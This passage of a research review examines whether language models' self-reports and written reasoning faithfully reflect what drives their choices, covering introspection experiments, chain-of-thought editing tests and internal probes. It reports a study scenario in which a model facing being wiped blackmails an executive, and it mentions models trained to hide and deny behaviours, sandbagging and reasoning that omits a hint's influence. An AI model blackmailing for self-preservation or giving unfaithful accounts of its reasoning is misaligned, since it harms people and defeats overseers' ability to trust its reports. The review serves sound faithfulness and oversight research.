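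The third experiment is the most relevant to ordinary agents, which are not trained to use random weights before they are deployed. The models chose for 100 characters who had not appeared in the training data, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, so they relied on their own ideas of what each would like. Training on accurate reports about the original characters raised the correlations for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

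This is encouraging, but it no longer rules out guessing, since common knowledge could produce both the choice of cereal and the report. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. They had to report how heavily they weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, but the prompt didn't explain what a negative number means. A model that strongly avoids noise might sensibly answer 80, because noise has a large effect on its choices, and be marked wrong. A hundred worked examples would teach it the intended meaning without adding any self-knowledge. One check would be to train a different model on the same examples and see whether it describes these weights equally well.

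Training on reports can also change the behaviour that the reports describe. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to describe one of their own tendencies, the models' predictions improved, but the tendency shifted. They conclude that testers should measure the behaviour again after training and compare the report with the new measurement. Plunkett and colleagues appear to have estimated the unplanted weights before they trained the reports, so 0.71 and 0.70 may not exactly describe the trained models' current choices.

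Researchers have also trained models to use words instead of numbers to report what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built hundreds of variants of one model, each with a known habit, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single add-on that makes any variant describe its habit. They tried it on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a worrying behaviour and deny it when asked. An investigating agent identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool. In a test with Qwen3 models, accuracy in describing new habits rose from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for one with 14 billion parameters.

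The add-on worked less well on behaviours the model had from the start. It described two of these in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers had added the same behaviours later. With the add-on, models that did not underperform on purpose still claimed to in 15.8% of answers, compared with 33.0% for two models that did. Its output is therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than as a finding.

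### Access to an internal state, or a learned self-description

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected to find the weights. Training on Macbeth's choices could have separately taught a model to choose by certain weights and to describe Macbeth as having them. The report would then be accurate, but the weights that drive the choice would play no part in producing it. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*.

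The difference matters when the rate changes. Suppose training gives the delivery agent a rate of 8 and also a stored description, "I treat a point of risk as worth about eight minutes," and a later update lowers the rate to 3. If the agent's report depends on whatever drives its choices, the report will change too. If the agent only repeats the stored description, it will still report 8 while taking the faster route.

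In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) provide some of the best evidence that models have access to facts about themselves that outsiders lack. They asked models about answers they would give without letting them write the answers first, for example "What would be the second character of your response?" They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained other models on the same kind of examples. Each model still predicted itself better than the other model did, an advantage it should not have had if only the examples mattered. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored only 31.8% on Llama. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

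In a test much like the delivery agent's update, Binder and colleagues also took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, which wouldn't happen if it were relying on a stored description of the old behaviour.

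This is good evidence that the model has access to something about itself, but probably not to its reasons. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the second character. An agent could predict in the same way that it will choose route A without knowing what rate led to that choice. The model's advantage in predicting itself also disappeared on a question closer to explanation, which was whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make it switch its answer. Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly for Llama 76.5% of the time.

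Later studies disagree about the extent of the self-prediction advantage. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that favour self-prediction without any introspection. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training on a Llama model and attributed the whole gain to the model's behaviour becoming more predictable. Binder and colleagues had checked for this in their own data and found that the advantage remained. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the training also barely improved the model's descriptions of its broader tendencies, whose average correlation with its behaviour rose from 0.18 to 0.19.

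By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that readers predicted a model's other answers better when given that model's own explanation than when given one from another model, even a stronger one. Some of this advantage could come from models seeing their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's results, since a model could explain particular answers well but describe its general tendencies badly.

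Plunkett's design grew out of an experiment by Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), *Tell Me About Yourself*, which trained broad tendencies into models instead of exact weights. Models that had learned from examples to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although the examples never used such words. Betley and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether the tendency caused the description or the same training produced both.

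Other researchers then replaced ordinary fine-tuning with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that models that had learned risk-seeking from only such a vector could still describe the tendency. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extended the approach to models trained to write insecure code or to make a user say a particular word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes the risk result as a sign that introspection at least partly explains these reports. But the result fits causal bypassing about as well, because a vector that represents "risk" could make a model both choose riskier bets and write the word "risk" more often, without either effect depending on the other.

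*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that accurate answers can come from a bypass. The researchers trained small models to state how active one of their own artificial neurons was, which is a much simpler report than one about trade-offs. The models did this well on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's activity with another value, the reports often didn't change to match, so the models must have been estimating the activity from something else that usually goes with it. Training on examples with overwritten values mostly fixed the problem. This fix may be hard to apply to trade-offs, because nobody can overwrite an exchange rate as cleanly as a single neuron's activity. Still, the result shows that training a model on correct reports, as Plunkett and colleagues did, doesn't ensure that its reports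 depend on what they describe.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit Plunkett's experiment with strong controls against guessing but agree that the reports may be stored self-knowledge. Before calling this introspection in a strong sense, they would require not only a causal link but also that the model represents its own state as a state of itself. A customer of the delivery agent doesn't need that, only a report that changes when the agent's rate does.

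### Replications on newer models

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the planted-weights experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose by the planted weights, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report them. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with the weights they used, which the researchers can't yet explain.

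They then looked for better training settings for the largest model and followed it over time:

| Training steps | Planted weights and weights used | Weights used and weights reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to make the choices long before it learned to describe them, and none of its training data contained a report. Between the two stages, its choices improved modestly while its reports went from nearly useless to quite accurate, so anyone who looked only at its choices would have no reason to suspect the change in its reports.

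The 0.83 is probably on the high side for this kind of training, because the researchers tried 15 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best average of choice accuracy and report accuracy. Results for Google's newer Gemma 4 models also varied. Some training runs of the 31-billion-parameter version produced accurate choices and accurate reports (at least 0.8), while every other run with accurate choices had a report correlation of 0.3 or less. In this family, report accuracy either rose along with choice accuracy, without a delay, or stayed low.

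Atkinson and colleagues also asked whether accurate reports depend on the same parts of the model as the choices. They built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported, and estimated how much each part of the newly trained material contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical contributions, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. This is evidence for a shared cause rather than a separate habit of self-description, at least for some of the models. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a score can't establish whether a particular model's reports and choices share a cause. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what the researchers call a correct confabulator, a model whose description happens to be right but has no connection to how it chooses.

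The connection between self-reports and behaviour may be weaker for attitudes that nobody deliberately trained into a model. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied steering vectors to four open models. The models filled in personality questionnaires and played two games in which continuing for more reward risks a loss. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people usually changed the questionnaire answers but had no clear effect on the games in any of 40 tests. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed play in all 16 tests but had only weak effects on the questionnaires. A change to an agent could therefore make it describe itself as more cautious without altering its behaviour.

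### People tested in the same way

Psychologists had the same argument about people decades earlier. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people make up reasons for their preferences from general theories about what ought to matter. On this view, the reasons are accurate when the theory happens to be right, but wrong when something unexpected influenced the preference. A similar worry about language models is that they make up their reasons from training data.

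Another line of work, following Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review, compared the weights that human judges reported with weights estimated from their ratings of many cases. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, summarise the results as showing real but partial self-insight that depends on how researchers measure it.

Their own study of 1,396 people who rated AI answers illustrates that dependence. People who said they cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to answers from models that other people saw as strong on it, but not to answers that scored higher on a text measure of the same quality. Concrete remarks were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, while general priorities did not predict that weight. If agents are similar, this is another reason to ask them for a rate instead of a general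 priority.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest human counterpart to Plunkett's experiment. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had counted. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. When people who relied on a single attribute were excluded, the averages fell to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes.

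Morris and colleagues think earlier studies underestimated people's self-knowledge because they assumed everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes. Only 40% of participants in the Morris study did so. The others took shortcuts, such as counting every attribute they cared about equally, and the researchers fitted a model to each person's way of choosing before estimating the weights. Testers of language models risk the same mistake when they fit a weighted sum to an agent that uses a cut-off rule.

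As a control for guessing, other people saw a participant's choices and earned money for working out the weights. Their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. The choosers therefore seem to have known something that their choices didn't reveal, although they may have been remembering similar decisions rather than directly accessing how they made these.

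Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models, at about 0.75, come close to the best human result, which they give as roughly 0.80 (the second study of homes reached 0.86). The two figures are hard to compare. The human figure is an average of separate correlations, each across one person's nine attributes, while the models' figure is a single correlation across 500 weights from 100 choosers. The people had not practiced reporting weights, so the fairer figures for the models are 0.54 and 0.50, from before they were trained to report theirs. But the people could remember the 100 choices they had just made, and had been told to notice how they were choosing. The models reported in fresh conversations, and their weights were random, so general knowledge could not help them guess.

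The comparison supports the idea that people, too, report their own weights imperfectly, and that such reports can still carry information. It doesn't show that models arrive at their reports in the way people do. Neither average is much help in judging an individual's reports. Some participants' reports were nearly perfect and others were worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured, including how insightful people considered themselves, reliably predicted whose reports would be accurate. The Qwen3 model's reports also couldn't be predicted from its choices, so a firm that wants to rely on its own agent's reports would have to test that agent.

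## Editing a model's written reasoning to see whether it drives the decision

In the planted-weights experiments, models reported their weights in separate conversations, so the reports could not have influenced the choices. A chain of thought comes before the decision and can influence it. Suppose the delivery agent writes: "Route A takes ten minutes longer, but Route B is two points riskier. I count a point of risk as 8 minutes, so A comes to 48 and B to 54. I'll take A."

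The agent may have reached its choice by writing these sentences, or it may have settled on A as soon as it read the route list and then written sensible reasons for it. There is some evidence that the second happens. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell from a model's internal activity, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. The text could be identical in both cases, so researchers edit it, keep everything else the same, and check whether the decision changes.

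### Five ways to edit the text

| Edit | What the tester does to the delivery agent's reasoning | What happens if the text drives the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Stops it after the first two sentences and asks for a route | The agent picks A less reliably, because it hasn't yet weighed time against risk |
| Insert an error | Changes the rate from 8 to 4 and lets the agent continue | The totals become 44 and 42, and the agent takes B |
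| Paraphrase it | Rewords the sentences without changing their meaning | The agent still takes A |
| Remove a step | Deletes the sentence about the rate and lets the agent continue | The choice becomes less predictable, unless the agent writes the rate again |
| Transplant it | Replaces it with reasoning from another case, such as one where the agent used a rate of 4 | The agent takes the route that the new reasoning favours |

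Paraphrasing the model's reasoning tests whether it contains a hidden code. If a neutral rewording changes the decision, something other than the text's plain meaning was affecting it.

For a trade-off, changing the rate is a better test than changing a fact. If the tester changes B's risk to 2% in the reasoning and the agent still takes A, it may have ignored its reasoning or noticed the mistake by checking the route list. The list doesn't include a rate, so an agent that still takes A after the tester changes the rate to 4 must be getting its rate from somewhere other than the written reasoning.

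Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, where its reasoning averaged four sentences. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The question sets ranked in almost the same order when they inserted errors into the reasoning instead. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, which is evidence against a code hidden in its wording.

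How much the model relied on its reasoning was barely related to how much the reasoning improved its accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, yet the model relied on it more there than on any other set except algebra. Larger models generally relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model.

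Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning, so they treated each test as ruling out one kind of unfaithfulness. A model that passes every test could still be unfaithful in some other way.

### Edits that disturb more than the meaning

Cutting a model's reasoning short can make its decisions look more dependent on that reasoning than they are. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Cutting the reasoning of Qwen3-8B in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without reasoning, this model speaks almost every time, so any damage to the text pushes it towards speaking. The difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, is the better measure of what the first half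 of the reasoning contributes.

Handwritten edits can have the opposite problem. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to wipe the model. In some runs, the model blackmails him. Inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern into its reasoning had little effect on the blackmail rate. These sentences fitted poorly with the surrounding text, and models often ignored or quickly overrode them. The researchers then restarted the model from the same point many times and kept the runs in which it expressed such a thought itself. This had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

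Removing a step is also hard, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues kept restarting the model until the idea stayed out of the reasoning. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Removing sentences that set out a plan had more effect. These results suggest that the stated motive of self-preservation did little to cause the blackmail, though a reader would naturally take it as the reason.

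### Harder tasks make the text matter more

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied how the effect of an error depends on task difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy on each set of questions in brackets.

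| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on the sets they found harder. The comparison between sets is imperfect, because the errors in school maths were changed numbers or operations, while those in the other sets were mostly false statements in words. The exam questions provide the clearest evidence, because they all had the same format and kinds of error. On these, Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in the subject "global facts".

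Jia and Mu also ran the missing combinations. Gemma followed only 6.5% of errors in words on school maths, so the kind of error does not explain the low rate there. On long arithmetic problems from the hard set, Gemma followed 64.5% of changed numbers but only 18.6% of errors in words. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty, but these arithmetic runs made up only about 5% of the data. The large gap between the two kinds of error in these runs suggests that an error also has to affect something the model needs for its calculation. A better test of the delivery agent would therefore change the rate or a total rather than add a vague remark against route A.

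Some of the 40.9% comes from labelling errors. Two people checked a random sample and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the hard-reasoning cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The order of the three sets stayed the same, with 15% for the exam questions and none for school maths.

Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks a model ignores its own reasoning. That would explain why models rarely followed planted errors, but a model that reads its reasoning carefully would also reject them. The DeepSeek model, which its developers trained to reason at length, followed few errors even on questions it often got wrong. Jia and Mu think this training taught it to check its work.

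### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

People who read a chain of thought usually pick out a few sentences as the real reasons. Du and colleagues tested how well language models can do this on maths problems. They used the same method as for their moral dilemmas, restarting a model from each step (here 50 times) and calling the step consequential if it met the 10-point threshold. In the small model they studied most closely, only about 2% of steps met it.

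Steps that read alike could have very different effects. In one geometry problem, the model twice wondered whether it had made a mistake. This had no effect the first time, but the second time the model found a sign error, and the chance of its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

Language models that judged the steps from the text alone did poorly, and the best one scored about a ninth of what the researchers estimated was achievable given the noise in their measurements. The researchers also trained models for this task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that the stronger ones ranked highest. Of those steps, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, compared with 8% to 16% when it was right. Some of the success on wrong answers may come from an easy clue, since the model often went wrong in the same step where it gave its answer.

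These were maths problems and the judges were not people, so someone reading about two routes may do better. A step can also be necessary without counting as consequential. If the delivery agent always works out that B costs 54, restarting it just before that step changes nothing, because the agent will do the sum again. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that the most decisive-sounding sentence in an agent's reasoning had the most influence.

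### From reasoning to conclusion, and from conclusion to action

The path from text to decision has two links. The conclusion should follow from the reasoning, and the action should follow from the conclusion. Either can break in the delivery example:

| Agent | Totals it writes | Conclusion it states | Route it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A 48, B 54 | A | A |
| Conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning | A 48, B 54, "not a big difference" | B | B |
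| Action doesn't follow from the conclusion | A 48, B 54 | A | B |

The agent in the middle row wrote that it uses a rate of 8, but choosing B implies a rate below 5. A tester who compares only the stated conclusion with the action would miss this inconsistency.

Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured both links in language models playing poker. For each decision, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its equity (its estimated chance of winning), the pot odds, a rule and a decision. The pot odds are the chance of winning at which calling (matching the current bet) breaks even. If a call costs 10 chips and the pot holds 30, the pot odds are 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. The rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

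In one case, the model wrote that its equity was 0.42 and its pot odds were 0.25, which meant that under the rule it should raise if its equity was above 0.30. It calculated the 0.30 threshold correctly, but wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" it and called. In 60.6% of 791 decisions, the model took the action that the rule implied given a computer estimate of its equity. In 65% of the errors that Wang could interpret, the model made a reasonable estimate but then contradicted the rule, as it did here. Another 19% came from a badly wrong estimate, and the rest were borderline. In 97% of the cases where the model misapplied the rule, it should have raised but did something more cautious.

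Wang describes this as a failure to apply a rule that the model had stated correctly. But the prompt supplied the rule and told the model to write it out, so the model may have copied the rule and then decided on some other basis. Wang acknowledges that the rule simplifies good poker, so a cautious call isn't necessarily bad. Either way, the written reasoning was misleading, because a reader who applied the stated rule to the stated numbers would have predicted a raise.

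In another test, Wang gave models the rule, and they did no better at choosing the reference action. This is weak evidence that knowing the rule doesn't help, because the prompt forbade written reasoning and allowed either a call or a raise whenever equity exceeded the pot odds. A model could therefore follow the rule by calling and still be marked wrong.

The other link, from conclusion to action, was much stronger. Wang measured it both with a program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "best to call" and with a line beginning "DECISION:" that the models had to write before acting.

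| Model | Conclusion and action differ, by phrase search | Conclusion and action differ, by decision line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 33.3% | 0.0% |

Models often mention several actions before choosing one, and the phrase search frequently picked out the wrong one. It also found no conclusion in between a quarter and just over half of the decisions. A study that relied on phrase searches could therefore report that a third of a model's actions contradict its conclusions when almost none do. The decision line is also a limited test, because it comes right before the action and the model only has to repeat what it has just written. An agent that announces a plan and acts on it an hour later has more chance to depart from it.

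A driving experiment supports the idea that models do what their text concludes. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, edited the reasoning of a model that picks a driving direction from camera images. Replacing the reasoning with a fixed text that didn't match the scene cut the model's score from 72.1% to 11.8%. Keeping the model's own reasoning but randomly reversing the directions in it cut the score to 16.8%. The reversed words mostly stated the conclusion, so the second result is little evidence of whether the model's reasons had led to that conclusion. Although the text could control the decision, the model didn't need it to decide well, since a version that wrote no reasoning scored 73.5%.

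### Do simple trade-offs need written reasoning?

Defenders of written reasoning argue only that it is informative when a model can't do the task without it, because the model then has to write down intermediate results to use them. Macar and colleagues credit this argument to Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025). The results on task difficulty fit it, and so do Lanham and colleagues' addition tests, where reasoning changed the answers to hard sums more often than to easy ones.

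Choosing between two routes probably doesn't require written reasoning, because it takes only one multiplication and one addition per route. Freedman and Toni's models weighed four attributes at once, and a weighted sum predicted most of their choices even when the models didn't think before answering. An agent with preferences that stable can pick a route without writing anything, so the reasons it does write may have no effect on its choice.

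In the emergency-department study, some models followed the cost ratios in the prompt only when they reasoned first. The delivery agent's written reasoning is therefore more likely to affect its decision if its operator has told it to count a point of risk as 8 minutes than if it is following its own habits. But those habits are what a customer most needs an explanation to reveal, since the operator already knows the instructed rate.

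Reasoning can also change a choice that doesn't require it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models that act against their own moral judgement under pressure. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting moved their choices towards that judgement, more than a non-moral task of the same length did. For one model, just naming the relevant moral rule produced about a third of the effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) studied risky choices by altering a model's internal activity to imitate emotions such as fear. In several tasks, altering it only during reasoning shifted the model's choices about as much as altering it throughout. The researchers take this as a sign that much of the influence runs through the reasoning. However, when the model answered, it may have drawn on the altered internal activity as well as the written reasoning.

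A tester can check a particular agent by having it choose between many pairs of routes, with and without written reasoning. If the choices are nearly always the same, the agent doesn't need the text to make them. The tester should include pairs that are nearly tied at the agent's trade-off rate.

### Text that matters can still leave out a cause

Suppose every edit to the delivery agent's reasoning changes its choice as expected. This shows that the text affects the decision, but something the text doesn't mention may have affected what the agent wrote. Zaman and Srivastava argued that hints can work this way, and Macar and colleagues tested the idea with transplants.

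Researchers gave a model exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions where the hint had worked and, for each one, a chain of thought that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, adding one sentence at a time, and had the model finish it 100 times from each point. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence was responsible. The model also wrote "Wait", which often signals that it is reconsidering, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

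The transplanted reasoning affected the answer, since the second prompt contained no hint. But it did not fully explain the original answer, because it left out the professor. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and regard it as a real but biased thought process rather than a justification for an answer the model had already chosen.

They found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate whose name suggested either a Black woman or a White man, with the rest of the résumé unchanged. Sentences in its reasoning that called the candidate overqualified were among those that pushed it most strongly towards refusing. Differences in which kinds of sentence appeared accounted for on average 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. A rejected candidate could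 read that they were overqualified, and that sentence could have contributed to the decision, even though their name had made the model more likely to write it.

The same test would work for the delivery agent's listing order. The tester takes reasoning that the agent wrote when A was listed first and puts it into a prompt that lists B first. It is best to cut the reasoning off before it names a route, because the agent may otherwise just copy that answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that models sometimes did this when given another model's reasoning. If the agent picks A more often with the transferred reasoning than with reasoning it wrote when B was listed first, the listing order has influenced its choice through sentences that mention only time and risk.

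## Measuring the causes of a decision inside the model

The tests described so far use only what a model reads and writes, and some influences don't show up in what it writes. In 11.8% of cases where the models Young tested followed a hint, neither the reasoning nor the answer contained any of the hint's keywords. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine the calculations that produce the text.

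A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). In gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, each list has 2,880 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from these activations. To build one for the delivery agent, a tester could record activations for a few thousand route lists, train the classifier to recognise which route lists put route A first, and check it on new ones. An activation edit changes the activations while the model runs. The tester can add a fixed pattern, as in the steering experiments, or paste in activations from another run, and then see whether the agent picks a different route.

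A probe can show whether the agent has registered a factor that its report omits. Probing at successive points in the reasoning can also show when the agent settled on an option. Editing the model's internal state can test whether a factor changes the choice, even when the factor can't be deleted from the prompt because the agent inferred it.

### When the model settles on an answer

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: using a probe, cutting the reasoning off and making the model answer at once, and having another language model read the text so far and name the answer it points to, if any. If the first two methods succeed much earlier than the third, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal.

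On MMLU exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the reader reached similar accuracy later. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three began near chance and improved at more similar rates. The table shows the average difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of change in accuracy. A value near zero means that each new stretch of text helped both about equally.

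| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and using the probe's answer, kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU and cut token use by 68%.

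The model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of the steps in these consistently confident responses and 4.5% of the steps in the others. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty. But a reader who sees "Wait, let me reconsider" can't tell which kind of response it came from.

Choosing between two routes is easy, so the delivery agent may well settle on A before it writes anything. Its report could still be true, since the agent could have settled on A because of the risk and then correctly written that the risk was the reason. A probe for the final answer shows when the agent decided but not why. To learn more, a tester could run the probe at the start of the reasoning for many pairs of routes and fit a choice model to its predictions. If these early predictions implied a rate of 8 minutes per point, that would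 be evidence that the agent's trade-off was in place before the written reasoning began.

On some tasks, models take longer to settle on a decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a direction. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it stabilised, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also explicitly committed to a move in the text, its preference had nearly always stabilised first, by a median of 523 tokens. The researchers could identify the point of stabilisation only by looking back from the end, so a live monitor could not detect that it had been reached.

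### Comparing beliefs, values and actions

Okcu and colleagues also asked whether the model's moves fit its beliefs and preferences. They trained probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, about whether it held the key and about whether the door was open. They estimated its preferences by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's actions to the values that would make those actions likely. They used the same kind of softmax formula as the study of medical diagnoses, but with values instead of losses, so a move is more likely if it leads to a higher-value situation. The value of the situation after move *a* is *g*(s_a).

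The belief-action gap is the expected value that the agent loses by not taking the best move given its beliefs:

R = max_a′ E[g(s_a′)] − E[g(s_a)],

where E is the average over the situations the agent might be in, weighted by how likely the probes rate each one.

Suppose the delivery agent has a rate of 8 and thinks B's risk is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. B's total is then 38 or 54 minutes, an average of 46, while A's is 48. If the agent takes A, the gap is 2 minutes. Not knowing B's risk causes a separate loss of 3 minutes, because an agent that knew it would take B at 1% and A at 3%, averaging 43 minutes instead of the 46 from always taking B. Okcu and colleagues calculate this loss too, as the value of knowing the true situation.

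The study compared moves the model made without reasoning with moves it made after reasoning, over 3,194 decisions. The table shows the probes' accuracy on situations that were not used to train them.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true situation | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Probe correct about the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe correct about the exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
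| Probe within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |

After the model reasoned, its moves fitted the estimated beliefs and values better, although the beliefs looked less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that some bad moves come from how the model turns information into action, not from missing information. In three cases they describe, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. A delivery agent could also estimate both risks correctly and still take a route that is worse by the agent's own exchange rate.

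The wall cases are easier to interpret than the drop in the gap. The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. A gap calculated from values that barely predict the model's moves may mostly reflect errors in the estimates. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on quite the same scale. The loss of precision is also uncertain, because the probes used only the last three tokens of the prompt or of the reasoning, and the model could still attend to the grid when it chose a move.

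### A factor can be readable without being used

A probe alone can't refute the agent's report, because a model can represent information without using it in the decision. If the route list includes a tracking number, for example, a probe may well be able to recover its last digit from the agent's activations, but that wouldn't show that the digit influenced the route. The same is true of factors that are more likely to matter.

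| What the agent reports | What the tester finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| It chose A because of the risk | A probe can read B's risk | Very little, since the agent has just read the list |
| It chose A because of the risk | Editing the activations that represent B's risk doesn't change the route | Some evidence against the report, but the agent may have another copy of the information |
| It doesn't mention listing order | A probe can read the order | Very little, for the same reason |
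| It doesn't mention listing order | Neutralising the order in the activations changes the route | The report probably leaves out an influence |

A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes using one token at a time did little better than chance, but probes that combined information from all the tokens so far could predict the answer.

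Editing a model's activations tests their influence more directly, but the edits often fail to change the decision. Okcu and colleagues found that activations at one point near the end of the reasoning predicted fairly well how strongly the model preferred its current move. Adding a pattern associated with a different move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern of the same size. Pasting in all the activations for up to 12 tokens from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. By contrast, adding a written sentence in favour of the second-choice move usually changed the model's preference.

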